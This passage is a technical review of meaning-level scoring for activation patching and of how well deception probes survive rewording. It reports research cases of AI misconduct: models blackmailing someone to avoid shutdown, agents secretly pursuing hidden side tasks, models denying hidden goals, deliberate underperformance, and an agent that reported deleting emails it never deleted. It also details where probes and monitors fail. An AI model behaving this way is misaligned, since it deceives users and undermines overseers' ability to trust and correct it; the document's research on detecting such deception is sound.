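The simplest method is to use a fixed list of paraphrases. The researcher writes down as many wordings of the answer as possible, feeds each one to the model after the prompt, multiplies the probabilities of its tokens and adds up the products. Each wording must include its end token. Otherwise the probability of "No" includes the probability of "No, it isn't", and the total counts that response twice. The total has no sampling noise and an ordinary gradient, but it leaves out every wording that isn't on the list. If a patch moves probability from a listed denial to an unlisted one, the score falls even though the verdict is the same. The researcher can check for this by sampling responses with and without the patch and counting how many of the denials are on the list.

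A second approach is to sample responses, group them by meaning and count. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Sample several responses to the same prompt.
2. Let the first response start a cluster.
3. Compare each further response with one member of every existing cluster. Ask an entailment model, such as GPT-3.5, whether each of the two answers entails the other in the context of the question.
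4. If both directions hold, add the response to that cluster. If it matches no cluster, let it start a new one.
5. Estimate the probability of each meaning as the share of responses in its cluster.

To measure a patching effect, the researcher should cluster the patched and unpatched responses together. Clustering them separately would not show which patched cluster corresponds to which unpatched cluster.

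The researcher can also skip the clustering and have a judge rate each response on a fixed question, such as "Does this response deny that Chicago is in Canada?" The score is the average rating. The question defines the class, so nobody has to list the wordings or decide afterwards which clusters count as denials.

Finally, the researcher can derive the score from example texts. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, do this for 50 concepts. They had GPT-4.1 mini continue open-ended prefixes, sometimes expressing the concept and sometimes staying neutral. They then built a vector r that assigns 1 to each vocabulary token that occurs only in the texts about the concept, and 0 to every other token. The score is the total probability of the tokens marked 1. The vector is a simple direction in output space, because the examples select the tokens and the weights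 aren't trained. A list for refusal might contain "cannot" and "won't", so the score would ignore the choice between them. It would also count the "cannot" in "I cannot wait to help". For longer outputs, Shafran and Geva add up the effects at successive positions, so a response that keeps repeating the concept's words can score higher than one that expresses the concept once.

Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Outcomes*, do learn the score. One of their examples is an AI tool that changes the notes doctors write, in ways that the hospital can't specify in advance. They represent each text as an embedding and search for a function g, with values between 0 and 1, that maximises

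θ(g) = average of g with the tool − average of g without it

In a patching study, the patched responses would replace the notes written with the tool. The method could reveal effects nobody had thought to look for, but the function picks up whatever changes most, which may be the tone. Wibisono and Wang point out that the embedding determines whether the function can use style, content or both. A flexible function can also separate two small groups of texts by chance, so the researcher should learn it on some of the responses and measure the effect on the rest.

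### Semantic entropy

Clusters of meanings also show how uncertain a model is about what to say. Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy for this purpose:

SE(x) = −Σ P(C | x) log P(C | x), for all meanings C

In their example with "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London", the entropy of the three wordings is 0.943 nats, but the entropy of the two meanings is only 0.325. The remaining 0.618 nats are uncertainty about how to say "Paris". Ahmed, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *Intent Factored Generation*, give the general identity for a model that first settles on an intent and then phrases it:

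H(response) = H(intent) + H(response | intent) − H(intent | response)

The last term is zero if every response reveals its intent, as in the Paris example.

Farquhar and colleagues used semantic entropy to detect confabulations, which are wrong answers that vary arbitrarily from one sample to the next. Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, it predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy. Both measures use sampled responses and their probabilities, so this is good evidence that variation in wording makes wrong answers harder to predict. Counting the distinct meanings among ten answers also works fairly well. Kuhn and colleagues found that this count had an AUROC of 0.79 on trivia questions, compared with 0.83 for semantic entropy.

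Semantic entropy doesn't depend on which meaning is likely, so it can't replace the class probability in a patching study. If a patch lowers the probability of a denial from 0.8 to 0.2 and the only alternative is agreement, the more likely answer changes from denial to agreement, but the entropy stays at 0.50 nats.

Semantic entropy is also harder to estimate than the share of responses in a chosen class. A small sample tends to miss rare meanings, which biases the entropy downward but not the share. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) found in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* that entropy estimates from the usual ten responses are too low on average. They reduced the error with a correction from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species a survey has missed. In a patching study, the bias may not cancel out between the patched and unpatched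 runs. If a patch makes the model produce many new meanings, ten samples will miss more meanings in the patched run, and the effect will look too small. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) presents a Bayesian estimator that needs 41% fewer responses on average for the same performance.

### Probes that predict semantic entropy

A probe can estimate semantic entropy without sampling several responses to each new question. To train one, *Semantic Entropy Probes* stores a model's activations for a question, samples ten responses, computes their semantic entropy and labels it high or low. This labeling doesn't require knowing the right answer. A logistic regression then learns to predict the label from the activations, taken either at the last token of the question, before the model has written anything, or near the end of a single response.

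The paper compares how well semantic entropy probes and accuracy probes detect wrong answers. Accuracy probes learn from labels marking whether the model's answer was right. On the type of question used in training, the two kinds did about equally well, with average differences of −2.0 to +2.8 AUROC points, depending on the model. On new types of question, the semantic entropy probes did better in all six comparisons, by 2.2 to 10.5 points. One possible reason is that accuracy labels depend on facts outside the model, so an accuracy probe may learn which topics the model is bad at in one dataset.

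The probes seem to track the model's uncertainty at least in part. When the researchers added a passage containing the answer to trivia questions, Llama 2 7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although its training data had no such passages. But some of the high scores reflect the type of question instead. One dataset has many yes-or-no questions, which allow few different meanings, so a probe can do well there by recognising them.

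These results don't show that a meaning-level label is better than a token-exact one, because nobody trained a probe on token-level entropy. The paper uses that entropy only as a baseline, computed from ten sampled responses, and this baseline beat the probes on new types of question. A fair test would train one probe on the entropy before clustering and another on the entropy after clustering, using the same activations and responses, and compare them on new questions.

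*SEReDeEP* (2025) applies such probes to systems that answer from retrieved documents, and reports a precision loss of about 10% compared with sampling. A probe's output could also serve as a target score for patching, since it has an ordinary gradient. But a component might change the activations the probe uses without changing the answers, so the researcher would still have to confirm the effect by sampling.

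### A gradient for a judge that has none

Attribution patching needs the gradient of the score with respect to each activation. A judge rates finished text, so no gradient can pass through the judge to the activations. But the probability of each text changes smoothly with the activations, so the gradient of the average rating can be estimated from the ratings and these probabilities.

Let a be an activation at some position in the prompt and J(a) the expected rating:

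J(a) = Σ P(s | a) × R(s)

The rating of a given text doesn't depend on a, so only the probabilities contribute to the derivative:

dJ/da = Σ R(s) × dP(s | a)/da

A small change in a probability equals the probability times the change in its logarithm, which gives

dJ/da = Σ P(s | a) × R(s) × d log P(s | a)/da

This sum is an average over the model's own responses. To estimate it, the researcher samples n responses, has the judge rate them, multiplies the gradient of each response's log-likelihood by its rating and averages the results. As in ordinary attribution patching, the estimated effect of a component is this averaged gradient times the difference between the component's activations on the two prompts. A single backward pass per response covers all components, so the number of judge calls doesn't depend on how many components there are. Reinforcement learning uses the same identity,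 known as the policy gradient, to train models on rewards that have no gradient.

The probabilities of all responses add up to one, so the average of d log P(s | a)/da is zero. The researcher can therefore subtract a constant from all the ratings without changing the expected result. Subtracting the average rating usually reduces the noise a lot.

We can check the formula on the earlier example with one-token answers, where "No" had a probability of 0.534, "False" 0.197, "Yes" 0.197 and all others 0.072. The judge gives 1 to "No" and "False". Raising the logit of "False" changes its log-probability at a rate of 0.803 and that of every other token at −0.197. The weighted average is 0.197 × 0.803 − 0.534 × 0.197 = 0.053. Differentiating the probability of a denial (0.731) directly gives the same result, 0.197 × (1 − 0.731) = 0.053.

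Shafran and Geva's analysis turns out to be the one-token case of this gradient, with their vector r as the rating. They write the effect of a small change in the activations as the covariance between r and the resulting changes in the logits, then split it into three factors:

Effect ≈ (spread of the logit changes) × (spread of r) × (correlation between the two)

For a list of tokens with total probability P, the spread of r is √(P(1 − P)), so this score, like the probability of a single token, hardly responds when the concept is very unlikely or nearly certain. In the paper's experiments, interventions that kept the text reasonably fluent gave about 94.5% of the added probability to tokens already among the top 2.5%.

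The log-likelihood has to come from the same distribution as the samples, so a researcher who samples at a temperature of 0.7 (which favours likely tokens) must also compute the gradient at 0.7. If the patch changes activations at response tokens, the gradient has to include those positions. The estimate is still linear, so it can fail for large changes, as it did when "No" and "False" swapped logits.

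### How many responses a patching study needs

Measuring the effect of a patch directly means sampling n responses with the patch and n without it. If about half the responses belong to the class, each one contributes a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The standard error of the difference between the two shares is

√(0.25/n + 0.25/n) = √(0.5/n)

| Standard error | Responses per arm |
|---|---|
| 0.07 | 100 |
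| 0.05 | 200 |
| 0.02 | 1,250 |
| 0.01 | 5,000 |

The researcher can spread these responses over many prompts, but has to repeat the patched arm for each component. At 5,000 responses per head, testing all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small takes 720,000 responses, and testing a model with 1,600 heads takes 8 million. Ten samples, the usual number for semantic entropy, would give a standard error of 0.22. Ten may be enough to flag an unreliable answer, but not to rank heads whose effects are a few percentage points.

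Two changes can reduce the number of responses needed for a standard error of 0.01. First, all components can share one unpatched arm. If that arm is very large, its noise almost disappears, and each component needs only 2,500 patched responses. Second, both arms can use the same random numbers. This helps when a patch has little effect, because many pairs of responses are then identical. If only 4% of the pairs get different ratings, about 400 pairs are enough.

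The judge-weighted gradient saves more because its noise is smaller when a patch affects the text less. Suppose the ratings typically differ from their average by 0.5, and a patch changes a response's log-likelihood by about 0.2 under the linear estimate. The standard error is then roughly 0.5 × 0.2/√n, or 0.01 with 100 responses. The same 100 responses can be reused for every component.

A researcher can also avoid the linear approximation without sampling again, by running the patched model on the stored responses and weighting each rating by P(s | patched)/P(s | unpatched). The weighted average estimates the patched model's expected rating. This takes an extra forward pass for each response and component, and it becomes unreliable when a patch changes the probabilities so much that a few responses have most of the total weight. A sensible plan would be to rank all components with the gradient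 and then sample the 5,000 responses per arm only for the top ten or twenty.

### Resampling the steps of a model's reasoning

Researchers already use large-scale resampling to study reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used it to find which sentences in the reasoning affect the final answer. They took 20 solutions to difficult mathematics problems by a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. For each sentence, they had the model continue 100 times from the text before it, and compared the final answers with those from 100 continuations that kept the sentence. The solutions averaged 144 sentences, so testing every sentence would take about 288,000 continuations.

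When a sentence is removed and the model continues from that point, it often writes the same sentence in other words. Such continuations don't show what would happen without the sentence, so Bogdan and colleagues count only those whose replacement sentence has a cosine similarity below 0.8 to the original. They measure a sentence's importance as the KL divergence between the distributions of final answers with and without it. By this measure, sentences in which the model makes a plan or expresses doubt mattered more than those in which it carries out calculations. In one problem, the model was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until it decided to convert the number to decimal first. That sentence sharply raised its chance of reaching the right answer, 19. Forcing the model to answer immediately after the sentence misses this effect, because the model hasn't done the calculation yet.

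This is a working example of resampling with a meaning filter, but the filter applies to the intervention, and the outcome is a mathematical answer, which has few alternative wordings. The threshold of 0.8 is the median similarity in the data, so it doesn't mark the point where the meaning changes. The filter probably also discards some of the most informative replacements, since "the answer is 19 bits" and "the answer is 20 bits" share almost all their words. When fewer than about ten replacements pass, the estimate becomes very noisy.

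Bogdan and colleagues also measured how sentences affect later sentences in two ways. First, they replaced a sentence and measured the change in the probability that the model later writes something similar to a given sentence. Second, they blocked all attention to the earlier sentence and measured the KL divergence at the later sentence's tokens, which is a token-exact measure. The two measures had an average correlation of only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Wording may account for some of the disagreement, but the interventions also differ, and blocking attention captures only direct effects.

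*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) also scores the outcome by meaning. In a scenario where models can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down, a judge sorted the final responses into six categories, from explicit blackmail to acceptance. Because models often drop an idea and bring it back a few sentences later, the paper's stricter measure keeps only continuations in which nothing similar reappears. Under this measure, statements about self-preservation had almost no effect on the outcome (a KL divergence of 0.001 to 0.003), while planning sentences had a larger effect.

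The result for self-preservation is fairly convincing, because models easily dropped statements about self-preservation and still chose blackmail about as often. The result for planning is weaker, because a continuation that never returns to the idea of sending a threat can hardly end with one. The filter therefore partly selects the outcome it is supposed to explain.

### Where these scores fail

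Clustering assumes that sameness of meaning is transitive, so if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Farquhar and colleagues rely on this when they compare a new response with only one member of each cluster. Suppose three responses estimate a crowd at "about 100", "about 110" and "about 120", and the entailment model accepts neighbouring figures as equivalent but not 100 and 120. If "about 110" comes first, all three responses form one cluster. If "about 100" comes first, "about 120" ends up alone. With equally likely responses, the semantic entropy is 0 in the first case and 0.64 nats in the second. A judge that rates every response against one fixed question avoids this dependence on order, though the question still needs a cutoff for which responses count as a match.

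Mutual entailment can also be too strict. Farquhar and colleagues asked when a television service had launched, and their method treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers, which made a consistent model look uncertain. McCabe and colleagues had a person sort GPT-4o mini's answers by meaning. On questions where all the answers meant the same thing, entailment clustering wrongly separated 11% of the pairs when it used a small specialised model to test entailment, and 20% when it used GPT-4o mini.

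*Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) gives similar examples, including two correct descriptions of heating ice that fail the test because they present the information in a different order. It proposes measuring the cosine similarity of the responses' embeddings instead. This tolerates more rewording, but contradictory answers that share most of their words can again be scored as similar. When McCabe and colleagues clustered embeddings, a looser threshold cut agreement with the human labels from 82% to 66% on questions with several distinct answers.

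A judge's mistakes matter most when they depend on style. If a judge recognises 90% of denials and wrongly accepts 10% of other responses, every effect shrinks to 80% of its true size, but the ranking of components stays the same. Suppose instead that the judge recognises 95% of blunt denials but only 80% of polite ones. If a model always denies the claim bluntly, a patch that makes half of its denials polite lowers the score by 7.5 points, even though the model still denies the claim every time. Ahmed and colleagues found that semantic entropy measurements were consistent across different judge models. This suggests that the choice of judge matters little, but the judges could all make the same mistakes on a certain style.

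A class can also combine behaviours with different causes. Farquhar and colleagues argue against grouping arbitrary errors, misconceptions learned from training data and lies told to obtain a reward under the word "hallucination", because their mechanisms differ. A model may also refuse for different reasons, such as because a request is dangerous or because it doesn't know the answer. If a patch raises the probability of the first kind of refusal by 10 percentage points and lowers the second by 10, the total probability of refusal doesn't change and the patched component seems irrelevant. Reporting the subclasses separately, as Macar and colleagues did with their six categories, would reveal both effects.

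Meaning-level scores also lack the additivity that makes logit difference convenient. Suppose "No", "False" and "Yes" all have a logit of 0, and the score is the log-odds of a denial. One component adds 2 to the logit of "No" and another adds 2 to that of "False". Each raises the score by 1.43 on its own, but together they raise it by 2, not 2.87. Both words express the same denial, so once one is likely, raising the other's logit adds less. Researchers therefore can't predict a whole circuit's effect by adding up the effects of its components, and have to test the circuit as a unit.

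### A validation set with two halves

Before using a meaning-level score in a patching study, a researcher should test it on pairs of responses with known labels. One half of the set should contain pairs that mean the same thing in different words, and the other half pairs with nearly the same words but different meanings. For the question of whether a response denies that Chicago is in Canada, the pairs could look like this:

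| Half | First response | Second response | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different words | "No" | "That isn't right" | Same |
| Different words | "False" | "Sorry, but Chicago is an American city" | Same |
| Similar words | "Chicago is not in Canada" | "Chicago is now in Canada" | Different |
| Similar words | "I doubt it's in Canada" | "I don't doubt it's in Canada" | Different |

The researcher should report the error rate for each half separately, because an average can hide a useless score. For example, a score that gives every response the same value makes no errors on the first half, and one that compares exact text makes none on the second. With 400 pairs in each half, an error rate of 5% has a standard error of about 1 percentage point.

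The pairs should include the model's own responses, both with and without patches, because patched models sometimes produce odd text that a judge handles badly. At least two people should label the pairs, which also shows how often people disagree about meaning. The researcher could get more pairs for the first half with Ahmed and colleagues' method, in which a model writes a short intent and then generates a response from it. Sampling several responses from one intent gives varied wordings. Someone still has to check them, because an intent such as "Chicago, Canada, location" fits both a response that agrees Chicago is in Canada and one that denies it.

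A last test applies the complete procedure to a change that should affect only the wording. The researcher adds "Answer formally" to the prompt, samples 5,000 responses with and without the instruction, and compares the scores. If the instruction shifts the score by 3 points while human raters find the same share of denials in both groups, the score depends partly on style. Patching a head could then shift the score by up to 3 points just by changing the style.

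## Do deception probes survive rewording?

A deception probe is a classifier that estimates from a language model's activations whether the model is being deceptive. Its estimate can be sensitive to wording even though, unlike a token-exact score, it doesn't depend on which words the model uses for a verdict. Activations carry information about the words of a text as well as its meaning, and a probe learns whatever separates its training examples. If the dishonest examples also differ from the honest ones in wording, the probe may learn that difference in wording.

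### How researchers train a deception probe

A common recipe is the one that Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tested in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. The researcher collects pairs of texts, one with an instruction to be honest and one with an instruction to be deceptive. The model reads both, and the researcher stores its activations in one layer at chosen tokens, such as the last token or every token of the response. A logistic regression then finds the weights that best separate the two groups:

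P(deceptive) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the vector of activations, w contains one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. If the probe covers several tokens, the researcher usually averages over them. Finally, the researcher chooses a threshold above which the probe flags a response, such as the score that only 1% of ordinary responses exceed.

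With this threshold, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses in more realistic tests. Its AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a random deceptive example a higher score than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

AUROC depends only on how responses are ranked, so it can stay the same when a change in wording raises the false positive rate. Suppose the scores of honest responses are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and a formal style raises every score by 1. The AUROC among formal responses is the same as before, but a threshold that flagged 1% of honest responses in the original style flags about 9% of them in the formal style.

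### Where the wording gets in

The most obvious confound is the instruction. Attention carries information from it to the response, so a probe can learn to recognise that the prompt asked for a lie. Jayabahu (2026) tested this in *The Truth Was Never Gone* with a game in which a model was supposed to tell a secret bit (0 or 1) to an ally and the opposite bit to a rival. When Jayabahu replaced the model's answers with text that stated no value, probes could still distinguish which instruction the model had received.

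Jayabahu also held out one wording of the instructions at a time and checked whether the probes could detect when the model actually lied to a rival. Only two of the five wordings had enough examples of both outcomes, and the AUROCs were 0.607 and 0.080, which means the second probe ranked the examples almost perfectly in reverse.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that the choice of training instructions explained about 70% of the variation in their probes' performance. The instructions differed in the kind of deception they targeted as well as in wording, so wording accounts for only part of that 70%.

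A probe can also pick up the topic of a text. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research note that their probe gave much lower scores to chat unrelated to deception, so it may partly detect text about deception.

The result can also depend on which tokens the probe reads. A LessWrong post, *A deception probe result changed*, describes how a fixed answer template affected a probe on Llama 3.1 8B. The template helped or hurt depending on whether the author averaged over the whole response or only the answer.

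### A near-perfect probe that failed on paraphrases

The clearest failure under rewording appears to be in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026). Zolfaghari fine-tuned two versions of each of five models, one on correct answers and one on plausible but wrong answers, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights (an adapter) and leaves the original ones unchanged. Zolfaghari then trained a linear probe to distinguish the "honest" version's activations from the "dishonest" version's on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

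Zolfaghari tested the probe on questions from MMLU and on 106 held-out TruthfulQA questions, reworded in three ways: replacing words, restructuring sentences, and translating the question into another language and back. The table gives the AUROCs, with averages over three training runs for Gemma 2 2B.

| Model | TruthfulQA | MMLU | Words replaced | Restructured | Back-translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
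| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.587 | 0.593 | 0.579 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.552 | 0.554 | 0.548 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.000 | 0.9999 | 0.529 | 0.530 | 0.524 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.560 | 0.561 | 0.559 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.9997 | 0.913 | 0.553 | 0.562 | 0.544 |

If each question supplied one honest and one dishonest example, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.04, so most of the paraphrase results are hard to distinguish from guessing. Zolfaghari concludes that the probe depends substantially on the phrasing of the training questions.

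This conclusion is doubtful because Zolfaghari doesn't report the probe's score on the same 106 questions in their original wording. The other results also fit it poorly. If the probe relied on the phrasing of its training questions, it should also have failed on the MMLU questions, which are worded quite differently from those in TruthfulQA, but it scored above 0.99 on them in four of the five models. Replacing a few words also lowered performance about as much as restructuring whole sentences, which suggests a cause common to all three tests.

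That cause may be the models themselves. Zolfaghari acknowledges that the paraphrase test may have used adapters trained with different settings, after the original computing environment was lost. A probe can also tell models apart by the effects of fine-tuning alone. When Zolfaghari fine-tuned two control models on random data unrelated to honesty, a probe distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. If the main probe had learned to recognise two particular adapters, it would do well on any questions with those adapters, including MMLU, and fail with newly trained ones, whatever the wording.

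Zolfaghari found that the fingerprint and honesty directions were barely aligned, with a cosine similarity mostly below 0.05. But the two directions separate different pairs of models, and each pair could have its own fingerprint. A better test would give the same models both the original and the reworded version of each question.

### A change of style

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) provides better evidence that wording can make a probe fail, because the honest and dishonest answers came from the same model. Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters answered factual questions under system prompts that asked for either honest or false answers. Kumar trained a logistic regression on the activations at the last token of each response. In the neutral style used for training, the AUROC was at least 0.998 for every model.

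Kumar then tested the probes on eight other styles: pirate, Shakespearean, childlike, academic, slang, robotic, poetic and sarcastic. In a second experiment, Kumar added four of these styles to the training data and kept the other four for testing. The Paper Notes summary of *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* gives these average AUROCs:

| Training data | Test data | 4B model | 27B model |
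|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral style | All eight styles | 0.759 | 0.485 |
| Neutral and four styles | The same four styles | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| Neutral and four styles | The other four styles | 0.979 | 0.983 |

The first and last rows cover different sets of styles, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain, but that difference can't explain a rise from 0.485 to 0.983. The 27B model's activations contained a signal that carried over to new styles, and the first probe did not use it.

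A likely reason is that the signal consists of many weak features. When Kumar restricted the probes to a single direction in the activations, their AUROCs were only 0.61 to 0.80, but with five directions they exceeded 0.90. Training a probe on one style does not favor the features that also work in other styles.

Between 29% and 41% of the answers labeled deceptive may have been correct, because the models sometimes gave the right answer despite the instruction to lie. Since the repaired probe has near-perfect AUROC on these labels, it must be giving such answers high scores too. Varied styles therefore seem to have produced a probe that robustly detects the instruction to lie rather than lying itself.

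### Negation and the two-dimensional truth probe

Negation is a harder test than a change in style, because adding a single word reverses the meaning. "The sky is green" and "The sky is not blue" are both false, but a probe trained only on affirmative statements can misclassify the second.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, take up an explanation by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) in which activations contain a general truth direction, G, and a second direction, P, whose relation to truth depends on the statement's polarity (affirmative or negated). Suppose that true statements have a value of 1 along G and false ones −1. Along P, true affirmative statements have a value of 2 and false ones −2, and these signs are reversed for negated statements.

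| Statement | Along G | Along P | Probe that adds G and P | Probe that uses only G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The sky is blue" | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| "The sky is green" | −1 | −2 | −3 | −1 |
| "The sky is not green" | 1 | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| "The sky is not blue" | −1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |

Both probes classify the affirmative statements correctly, so affirmative training data can't show which is better. The probe that adds G and P gets both negated statements wrong. Once the training data include negated statements, P no longer tracks truth, and the classifier has to use G. The same pattern could explain why true and false statements separated in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" in Marks and Tegmark's 13B model.

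Moustafa and colleagues tested a probe based on this idea, Truth2D, which reduces the activations to a truth and a polarity coordinate before classifying them. They used four kinds of lies from an existing benchmark, Liars' Bench, rather than negated versions of the same statements. Truth2D hardly improved on ordinary logistic regression, with an average AUROC of 0.475 compared with 0.473 over two layers of Mistral Small 3.1 24B. The largest gain, from 0.56 to 0.61, came on a task where models denied knowing the user's gender.

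Both probes did worst when models falsely denied having dangerous knowledge, with AUROCs of 0.13 to 0.15. They usually rated these lies as more truthful than honest answers, and separating truth from polarity didn't fix this. Probes trained and tested on the same kind of lie averaged 0.93, so the activations contained usable information.

Moustafa and colleagues also compared training on fabrications, exaggerations and omissions. No type was best throughout. In the earlier layer, for example, fabrications worked best for detecting wrong multiple-choice answers in harmful contexts, and omissions worked best for detecting denials of dangerous knowledge. A mixture of all three was never best, unlike Kumar's mixture of styles. One possible reason is that changing the style leaves the task the same, whereas inventing a fact and leaving one out may involve different processes in the model. The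 mixture also had only 1,000 examples, so it included fewer of each type than when that type was used alone.

Anthropic found a similar limit with models fine-tuned to say whether they had lied. Their AUROC was 0.95 on the types of lies used in training but about 0.70 to 0.75 on others. A probe that is robust to rewording can therefore still fail on new data because the lies are of a different kind.

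### Probes that transfer across wording

In some experiments, the wording mattered much less. Jayabahu tested 14 variants of the system prompt for the secret-bit game on Llama 3.1 8B and measured how well probes recovered the true bit when the model spoke to a rival. A single probe, trained on another prompt and then left unchanged, had an AUROC between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14 variants. Training a new probe for each variant gave AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, so much of the apparent sensitivity to the prompt came from retraining the probe.

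*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trained a probe to detect correct answers in their original wording, then tested it on reworded answers to new questions. The probe's AUROC was 0.926, about 7% lower than before the rewording. Differences in wording accounted for only 5.4% of the variance in the directions the probe used. However, this was an easy test, because the rewording only added openings such as "To be precise" to the answers.

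*Factual Confidence of LLMs* (2024) used fuller paraphrases, in which a model could change both words and syntax. Methods for estimating whether a model knows a fact gave stable results across ten sets of paraphrases. But these results measure performance over a whole dataset, which can stay the same even if estimates for individual questions change.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) report the broadest transfer in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes on 152,980 varied transcripts, then used the probes to detect AI agents that were secretly pursuing a second task. Their best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, although most of the training data was much simpler conversations. In many training examples, a user asks a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and the model replies "Yes" or "No". Either reply can be honest or deceptive, depending on the transcript, so the probe can't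 identify deception from the word alone.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also added a follow-up question to score an agent. They compared three questions, ranging from a general one about misaligned actions to one about "a hidden side task". The choice of question changed the AUROC by up to 0.33 in the smallest Qwen 3.5 model, but by at most 0.06 in the Qwen 3.5 models with 9 billion parameters or more. The questions also differ in how specific they are, so wording alone probably has a smaller effect.

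### A probe for meaning or for more wordings?

A probe for meaning should work on kinds of rewording absent from its training data. Kumar's probes, trained on varied styles, passed a limited version of this test by working on four new styles. But all eight styles were recognisable ways of writing the same kind of answer. The result doesn't show whether the probes would work on a new language, unusual grammar or misspelled words.

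In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) added typos to statements, scrambled their word order to resemble Yoda's speech in *Star Wars*, and translated them into French and Spanish. True and false statements became harder to separate, even with new truth probes trained on each altered dataset. Translation reduced the separation more than the unfamiliarity of the text would predict. The information itself seems to be less accessible in these wordings, so training probes on more varied text may not fully restore performance. Some of the loss could also come from typos and translation errors that changed the meaning.

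Negation was an exception. A non-linear probe trained on negated statements did as well as one trained on the originals, which suggests that earlier probes failed because of their training data. Adding a polarity direction uses this, but it handles only one feature of wording and still requires negated statements in the training data. In that sense it is a special case of varied training, in which the researcher knows in advance which feature will make the probe fail.

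A different approach is to average a probe's scores over several paraphrases, but no published study seems to have tested this on deception probes. If each wording adds independent random noise to the score, averaging over nine paraphrases cuts the noise's standard deviation to a third. But averaging can't recover a signal that the probe doesn't use, so it would probably do little for a probe that performs at chance in every style.

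Paraphrasing can also change the behaviour the probe is meant to detect. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) reworded scenarios that tempt models to deceive, and found that deceptive answers often became honest while honest ones mostly stayed the same. A probe that gives a low score to an answer that has become honest is correct. Researchers therefore have to label the new answers before they average the scores or count a changed score as an error.

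Hollinsworth and colleagues reduce the influence of wording in another way. They score the same transcript twice, once with "Yes" as the reply to the follow-up question and once with "No", and subtract one score from the other. This cancels the effect of a sarcastic style only if the style adds the same amount to both scores.

Researchers can also choose which features a probe may use. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* had a language model judge whether each direction in the activations seemed to represent deception in general, then trained probes on the highest-rated ones. On an insider trading task, this closed 78% of the gap between an ordinary probe and one with the best choice of directions, but it closed only 25% on a task where models deliberately underperform. The directions that ordinary probes weighted most seemed to represent surface features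 of the training data.

These remedies mostly address texts that differ in wording but not in honesty. A probe for meaning also has to separate texts with the same words when only one is a lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested this with two models trained to have different hidden goals. Both models denied having a particular goal, but the denial was true for only one of them. With the models' reasoning removed, the probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995. No classifier could have separated them from the words alone.

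Across eight such models, however, the probe's median AUROC was 0.908, and a simpler score reached 0.913. After a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", this score takes the log-probability of a reply admitting the lie and subtracts that of a reply denying it. It is token-exact, but a yes-or-no question leaves the model few other ways to word its answer.

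## Is ignoring wording enough to detect deception?

A detector that ignores wording can still miss lies, because a lie depends on the speaker's beliefs as well as on what the speaker says. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) defines lying as stating something one believes to be false, a definition taken from the philosopher Don Fallis. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) uses much the same definition and notes that in everyday usage, lying typically also requires an intent to deceive.

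The argument for meaning-level scores is that the same lie can be worded in many ways. In *AgentDecept*, a benchmark that checks agents' reports against a record of what they did, Gemini 3.1 Pro was asked to clean up a mailbox. It ran out of permitted queries and deleted nothing, but reported that it had deleted everything (Zhang, Yan et al., 2026). It could have written "All the emails are gone", "I've cleared them out" or "Your mailbox is clean". All three are the same lie, so the probability of any one wording would be a poor measure of how likely the agent is to lie.

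### The same report with different beliefs

Whether the report is a lie depends on what the agent believes. In this example, the agent's belief comes from the mail service's response.

| Report | Agent saw the deletion succeed | Agent saw the deletion fail |
|---|---|---|
| "I've deleted the emails" | Honest | Lie |
| "I couldn't delete the emails" | Lie | Honest |

A perfect meaning-level score distinguishes the two reports however they are worded. But it gives "I've deleted the emails" the same value whether the agent saw the deletion succeed or fail. If the four combinations of report and outcome are equally common, a score based only on the report has an AUROC of 0.5 for detecting deception.

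Whether the emails are really gone doesn't settle whether the agent is lying. If the mail service wrongly confirms the deletion, an agent that repeats the confirmation is making an honest mistake. A lie can also be true by accident. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth and colleagues count any statement that the model believes to be false as a knowing falsehood, even if it turns out to be true. If the user asks for a play in which an office worker says "I've deleted the emails", the model isn't claiming anything about the mailbox.

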